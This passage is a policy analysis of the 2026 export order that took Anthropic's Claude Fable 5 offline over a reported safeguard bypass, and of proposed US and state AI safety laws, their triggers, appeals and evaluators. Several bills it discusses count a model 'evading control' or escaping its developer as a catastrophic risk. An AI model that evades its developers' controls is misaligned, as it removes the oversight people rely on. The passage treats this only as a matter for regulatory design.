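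Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the public evidence favours Anthropic's view that the flaw was narrow. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw. Officials also had to decide on 12 June without the results of two weeks of joint testing. A halt of a few days while CAISI checked the report would have been easy to defend, even if the alarm turned out to be false. Keeping Fable 5 offline for 18 days is harder to justify if weaker models that remained on sale could do the same thing.

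Some people suspected that the order was politically motivated. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this proves that the order was a punishment. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to raise a false alarm. But the government could have answered the suspicion much more convincingly by publishing a technical finding.

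### What a safety law would have required

The table compares the June order with rules that American safety regulators already follow.

| Requirement | The June order | An existing safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Published grounds | A private letter, with a legal ground but no supporting facts | The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX was public and gave reasons |
| Trigger | An "unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence | The FDA can halt an early drug trial over a significant risk to participants, or a lack of information about risks |
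| Technical finding | None published | NRC staff must show "adequate evidence" if a company contests an immediate order |
| Deadline | None | The FDA has 30 days to answer a company's full response to a hold |
| Appeal | No ordinary review by a court | A company can ask an NRC presiding officer to lift an order's immediate effect |

The order had a legal trigger, but one that didn't fit the problem. Officials' public concern was that people of any nationality could bypass Fable's safeguards. The regulation Lutnick cited is about foreign military intelligence, so the department had to describe a cybersecurity flaw as a risk of diversion to countries such as China and Russia. That risk was real enough, since spies could presumably have used the same bypass. But the regulation set no threshold for how serious a flaw must be, or how far a model must outperform existing tools, before officials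 could act.

Anthropic also had no way of knowing what would get the order lifted. The licence requirement applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, exempts most export control decisions from the general law on agency procedure and judicial review. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its authority, as Legion did, but it cannot use the usual route for asking a judge whether the department's reasoning and evidence were adequate. The exemption is harder to defend for a product that, according to Anthropic, reached hundreds of millions of people than for a shipment to a foreign weapons programme, where Congress may have wanted the government to act secretly and quickly.

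On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. They requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other models had the same capability, what criteria would be used to restore access and who would decide. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the law on emerging technologies. Kessler told the July hearing that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one. He did not address the separate process for emerging technologies, although Lutnick had also relied on that law.

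In its statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days earlier, with third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. Anthropic has since put a draft bill to Congress, which suggests its support is sincere, though a company can support a power in general and still object whenever the government uses it.

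### What Anthropic promised in return

According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick withdrew the controls after Anthropic committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised designated agencies computing power for government tests and earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

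Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government got a quick fix to a released model and better access to future ones. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could produce the same results, the access mattered much more than the fix.

The detailed terms of the commitments remain secret. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The commitments also bind only Anthropic, so they give other developers no guidance on what the government expects of them.

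### The changes to OpenAI's Sol

The government delayed the general release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a request. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do before its launch, and they asked the company to start with a small group of partners. Lutnick warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had agreed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI opened Sol to about 20 partners whose names it had shared with the government.

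Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI tested the model and that OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after the administration approved it. That day Altman told CNBC (2026) that government testers had found problems and that OpenAI had made "many changes". The company had argued that some of the behaviour was useful and should stay. Altman did not say what the changes were, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge how much safer the changes made the model.

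Altman called the government's technical work impressive, though he had reason to be polite to officials who would review his next model. OpenAI had been more critical when the preview began. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

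The review was officially voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the order take Claude Fable 5 offline. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's process. This gives the government something close to an approval power without a licensing law, because a developer that refuses to wait risks an export order. The arrangement continued with OpenAI's later model Astra. Altman stressed in September that the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish its framework for these reviews, so smaller developers and the public have to guess what a model must do to pass.

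### Where export control reaches too far or not far enough

The June order affected many people who had nothing to do with the reported flaw. American security teams lost tools they were using to find weaknesses in their own systems, and allied governments discovered how much they depended on decisions in Washington. The ban on foreign employees could have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from working on the repair. Mythos 5 went offline as well, although the report concerned Fable's safeguards and only selected organisations had Mythos. Officials may have had a separate reason for including it, since Semafor reported that they were worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China.

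It is unclear how much of this breadth was accidental. Lutnick's letter barred only foreigners, and American users lost access because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users. But if officials had already asked the company to take Fable 5 down altogether, as both sides' accounts suggest, they probably welcomed the wider effect on that model. The ban on Anthropic's staff looks more like a mistake, and Lutnick partly reversed it two weeks later.

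A similar order in future might not stop a model completely. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. A developer that can reliably check nationality can obey an export order and keep selling to Americans. Export controls also do little about a model that a company's American employees use internally, or one whose weights are already public. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that rules designed to control what crosses borders are a poor fit for a capability that people use remotely.

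In the power-grid case, the Commerce Department could send a letter the day it heard the evaluator's warning. But a developer that could verify its customers' nationality could still release the model to Americans on schedule, and an American attacker could use it against the grid.

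## American bills for an AI safety regulator

No federal law gives an American official a power designed to stop a dangerous AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls for that purpose in June 2026. Members of Congress have proposed bills to fill this gap. The weakest would make developers submit their models for testing, and the strongest would ban the release of an advanced model without a licence. None has become law. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, but these mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

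None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against rules that "smother American innovation" and that President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

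### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would cover models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest duties. The obligations grow with the developer's size, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI over three years, would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator with a federal licence.

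A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large. One that spent $20 billion on training but sold almost nothing would not be subject to the audits or the evaluators, even if it was using a very powerful model for its own research. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the government could still stop its model in an emergency.

The emergency power belongs to the secretary of commerce. Its trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping someone with a weapon (including a cyber weapon), by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The procedure has four steps:

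1. An evaluator that finds such a risk refers it to the secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. The order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding. It expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
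4. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

An order could restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release. It would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, neither of which was in the public record in June. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million over the full term of a provisional order.

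In the power-grid case, a licensed evaluator would have to refer its finding within three days, which leaves a week for a provisional order. The developer's defence that a competent attacker could do as well without the model would matter, because the bill counts only help that is not publicly available. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) exempts public information only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". The developer could cite manuals and existing hacking tools, but probably not a rival's chatbot. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by showing that weaker models could do the same thing, which might count for less under this bill. The wording stops developers from using each other's models as an excuse, but it could also let a secretary block one model while similar ones stay on sale.

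The standard for the evaluators' ordinary work is vaguer. They would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill gives no figure for the risk or the benefits, so two honest evaluators could easily disagree, and a developer that predicted enormous benefits could defend a considerable risk. Schwab and colleagues found that most of the world's rules on AI testing also fail to define what counts as a pass.

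Officials could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

Critics also doubted that the government could run the system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill establishes the official in charge, an under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary, in a single line of its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, evaluators' licences and modified models. *Congress moves at tech pace* supports the bill's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, but argues that the government could "still only act on large events". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical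 Changes* says that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation.

Trahan's revised bill answers some of these criticisms. It would create an Office of AI Security and assign evaluators to developers instead of letting them choose their own. It would also let officials issue corrective orders, which require a repair without stopping the model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though he and Trahan are still talking.

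### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Maloy is a Republican, so the bill is the only bipartisan one of the three that Hashim and colleagues compare. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised civil penalties and an emergency power over models that "pose a serious and immediate danger".

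The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

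The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary could stop a model but would not have the standards or resident evaluators meant to inform that decision. An official who heard the power-grid warning in the first year would be in much the same position as Howard Lutnick in June 2026, but would have a law suited to the problem.

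Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December, would create a full licensing system. A developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it, and licensed private evaluators would do the testing. Schiff (2026) had already argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that every company should have to accept independent monitors. Under a licence, the power-grid dispute would delay the release without anyone issuing an order, because the developer would need the regulator's approval.

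### Bills that require testing first

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senators whose 2023 framework included licences, introduced a narrower bill in September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Those that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

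The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) says the programme is meant to give Congress evidence for later regulation. Developers would therefore only have to hand over their models, and a bad test result alone would probably not block a release. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licences or a new agency. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the department could even consider nationalisation to prevent or manage superintelligence. Testing before regulating is sensible if Congress has time, since a year of tests would help it write better standards. But Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote a year after introducing the bill.

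Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill would establish an AI Risk Board, one of two boards he has proposed, at the federal standards agency. It would also require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* gives the minimum fine as $100,000 a day while the model remains available. A year of disobedience could therefore cost as little as $36.5 million, which a leading developer could easily afford.

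Warner's July bill also defines a frontier model by what it can do, covering models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). This definition would cover an efficient model that fell below a computing threshold, but a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had tested the model thoroughly.

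In September Warner proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. Developers would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in some cases. Senator Ted Cruz objected to the bill on 29 September, and it has not become law. Forty-five days would give testers enough time to compare attackers who have the model with attackers who don't. But a right of access does not determine what happens if the testers and the developer interpret the results differently.

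Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating a separate bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms that Reuters learned from aides and others involved. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed how strong this power should be or who would run the safety tests.

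### Anthropic's draft and the federal judge

Anthropic also wrote a bill, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October 2026. Its threshold for blocking a model is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, which is close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

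The main difference is that under Anthropic's draft, a judge in Washington would issue the order (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would then decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator (Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026).

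The judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would almost certainly consider that harm anyway, since it would be the reason for the case, but the wording gives the developer's lawyers an extra argument against the order.

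Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The department could not set standards for the evaluators or define a safe model.

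Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, because four months earlier a cabinet secretary had taken its best models offline with a letter that contained no evidence. Judges often approve search warrants within hours, but a warrant requires only probable cause. This draft would require the government to convince a judge, without deference, that a catastrophe was imminent. In the power-grid case, the evaluator could use three of the ten days to report its finding, leaving the department a week to build a technical case and win it. The FRONTIER Act protects the developer almost as well, while allowing a short-term order before the hearing, where the secretary bears the burden of proof.

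Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft handles company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the July FRONTIER Act does. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the draft.

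The table compares the original draft with four of the bills.

| Design | What triggers a block | Who decides | Who has to prove what | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | The secretary has to justify the order | Covered |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | A model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce secretary | The developer has to meet federal standards | Tests come before internal use |
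| MONITOR Act | The lack of a licence | A regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer has to qualify for approval | The licence is for release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Refusal to take part in testing | Energy Department | The developer has to submit the model | Tests come before sale |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold | A federal judge | The Commerce Department has to prove the risk | Covers a model's "use" as well as its release |

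Federal courts can review most final agency decisions, even if the law giving the agency its power doesn't mention appeals. Developers would therefore probably have some way to appeal under all of these designs, but an appeal that took six months to be heard would be little help if the model became obsolete before then.

### Amodei's November proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than his company's draft in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

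The waiting period targets internal use, which most licensing proposals regulate late or not at all. A large jump in capability would trigger it, so officials would not have to prove that the new model was dangerous. They would still have to define "much stronger", and a developer could try to avoid the wait by releasing several smaller improvements.

The case for blocking a training run is harder to prove, because nobody can show that a model which doesn't exist yet poses an imminent risk. The judge in Anthropic's October draft would therefore be badly suited to such cases. The government would need a different ground for blocking the run, such as the developer's failure to explain how it would contain the model. The developer would need a quick appeal, because idle computing power is very expensive.

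### A watchdog that the industry pays for

Another proposal is for a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also proposed a standards body for AI. FINRA has much stronger powers than most private organisations. Nearly every brokerage that deals with the public has to join, and members' fees pay for its work. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and hears appeals, after which a firm can go to court.

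In an AI version, the trigger would be a developer's breach of the body's rules, which the body would have to prove. The rules could cover internal use. The body could also pay salaries closer to those of AI companies, which government testers struggle to match.

But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and none of them is essential to its budget. An AI watchdog might depend on half a dozen companies, each of which would notice who voted for an expensive rule. A private watchdog also raises a constitutional problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision, finding that the Constitution probably does not allow a private body to use that much government power unsupervised. A private AI watchdog would probably need a federal agency to confirm any order to stop a release. A standards body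 without legal backing could write good tests but couldn't require anyone to take them.

### What the states have enacted

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to obtain a licence, and it gives the state no power to stop a release. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed.

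New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to read what developers submit. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes before signing it, and the final law lacks that ban.

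AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with a newer one in Illinois and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In the power-grid case, California could seek a penalty if the developer broke its own published framework. But the release would comply with SB 53 if the framework let the developer's safety team overrule an outside evaluator.

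California may soon go further. After recommendations on 18 November 2026, state lawmakers introduced several AI bills when their new session opened in December. One would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Others cover self-improving AI and data about workers and consumers, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports. The governor would still have to sign the bills.

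### The fight over federal preemption

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. Developers would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and a risk to the whole country arguably needs a national law. But preemption can leave the public less protected if the federal law is weak.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework so far but thought its preemption would make it harmful on balance. The July FRONTIER Act kept a narrower form of preemption, aimed at California's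 SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, that would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

Anthropic said in June that state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals, according to Quartz (2026). Its October draft would have overridden the same state laws and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The draft gave federal officials no authority to strengthen the rules later, so only Congress could have fixed a mistake.

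Opinion in Congress on overriding state AI laws has moved quickly. In September, 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking them to let states go beyond a federal minimum (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws. A final deal might still override them, because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and many Republicans and developers want preemption in return for their support.

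### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day Cruz objected to Warner's bill, the White House chose a voluntary accord. Such an agreement can start at once, without 60 votes in the Senate or 18 months of preparation. But it has no statutory trigger or burden of proof, and breaking it is not illegal. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

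Developers will probably comply with the accord, since they saw in June what the government can do to a company that displeases it. This makes the accord stronger than an ordinary promise but less predictable than a law. A future White House could drop the requirement or demand much more, and neither developers nor the public could cite a statute against it.

### Arguments about licensing

The main argument for licensing is that a developer knows its model best, and licensing requires it to share that knowledge before the public bears the risk. If the regulator does not act, the model also stays unreleased. Supporters can add that the United States already has something close to licensing. OpenAI waited for the administration's approval before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a formal version of that practice. If developers need permission anyway,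 published criteria and a right to appeal would improve the process.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. His concern has a solid economic basis, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over billions in revenue, while a new competitor can't. The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers. The July FRONTIER Act requires only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue to hire a licensed evaluator, so it would hardly burden a start-up. The exemption is less help to a serious challenger, which would have to pay the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders.

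A large company's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture by itself, because companies can also support rules they think are right. The specific provisions are better evidence. Self-certified evaluators and a ban on federal standards would help Anthropic, while a 90-day wait before using its best model would be expensive for it. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal to pay evaluators from a common fund, and Trahan's plan to assign them, would reduce capture without abandoning regulation.

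Licensing also gives officials a lot of discretion. A secretary who disliked a company's politics could interpret "unacceptably dangerous" to mean almost anything, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the leaders of a new agency would have little protection if they resisted the president. Congress can limit this discretion by requiring written findings, orders that expire and a quick hearing, as the FRONTIER Act does. But developers could design around a very precise trigger, and a new kind of danger might not meet it. The best compromise may be to allow broad discretion for orders lasting a few weeks and require much stricter proof for longer ones.

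Some critics doubt that officials know enough to judge frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that a government can recruit experts who do, though the EU began enforcement with only 36 people in its evaluation unit. The tests are also immature, so better staff would not solve the whole problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because its evaluations and audits depend on methods "that do not yet exist". Immature tests are a strong argument against a licence that claims to certify a model as safe, but a weaker one against a temporary stop in response to a specific danger, which requires a good test of just one capability. The tests are more likely to improve if a law creates demand for them.

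Powers that apply after release are hardest to use on open-weight models, because no one can recall the copies. A licence has an advantage here because it applies while the developer still has the only copy. The July FRONTIER Act would treat publishing a model's weights as a change that may require a new risk assessment, but wouldn't require approval. Since Chinese developers could publish a similar model some months later, an American licence would at best give defenders more time, and a permanent ban would mostly affect American companies.

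Critics also suspect that the companies have written their own thresholds. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion in Anthropic's draft also appear in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, so Anthropic did not invent them for its bill. How each law uses them matters more. SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a developer has to plan for and report on, even if the danger is not imminent, while Anthropic's draft makes them the minimum for stopping a model. Under the draft, a risk of 40 deaths would be too small for a blocking order, however likely it was. The FAA, by contrast, grounded aircraft after the door plug failure, in which nobody died.
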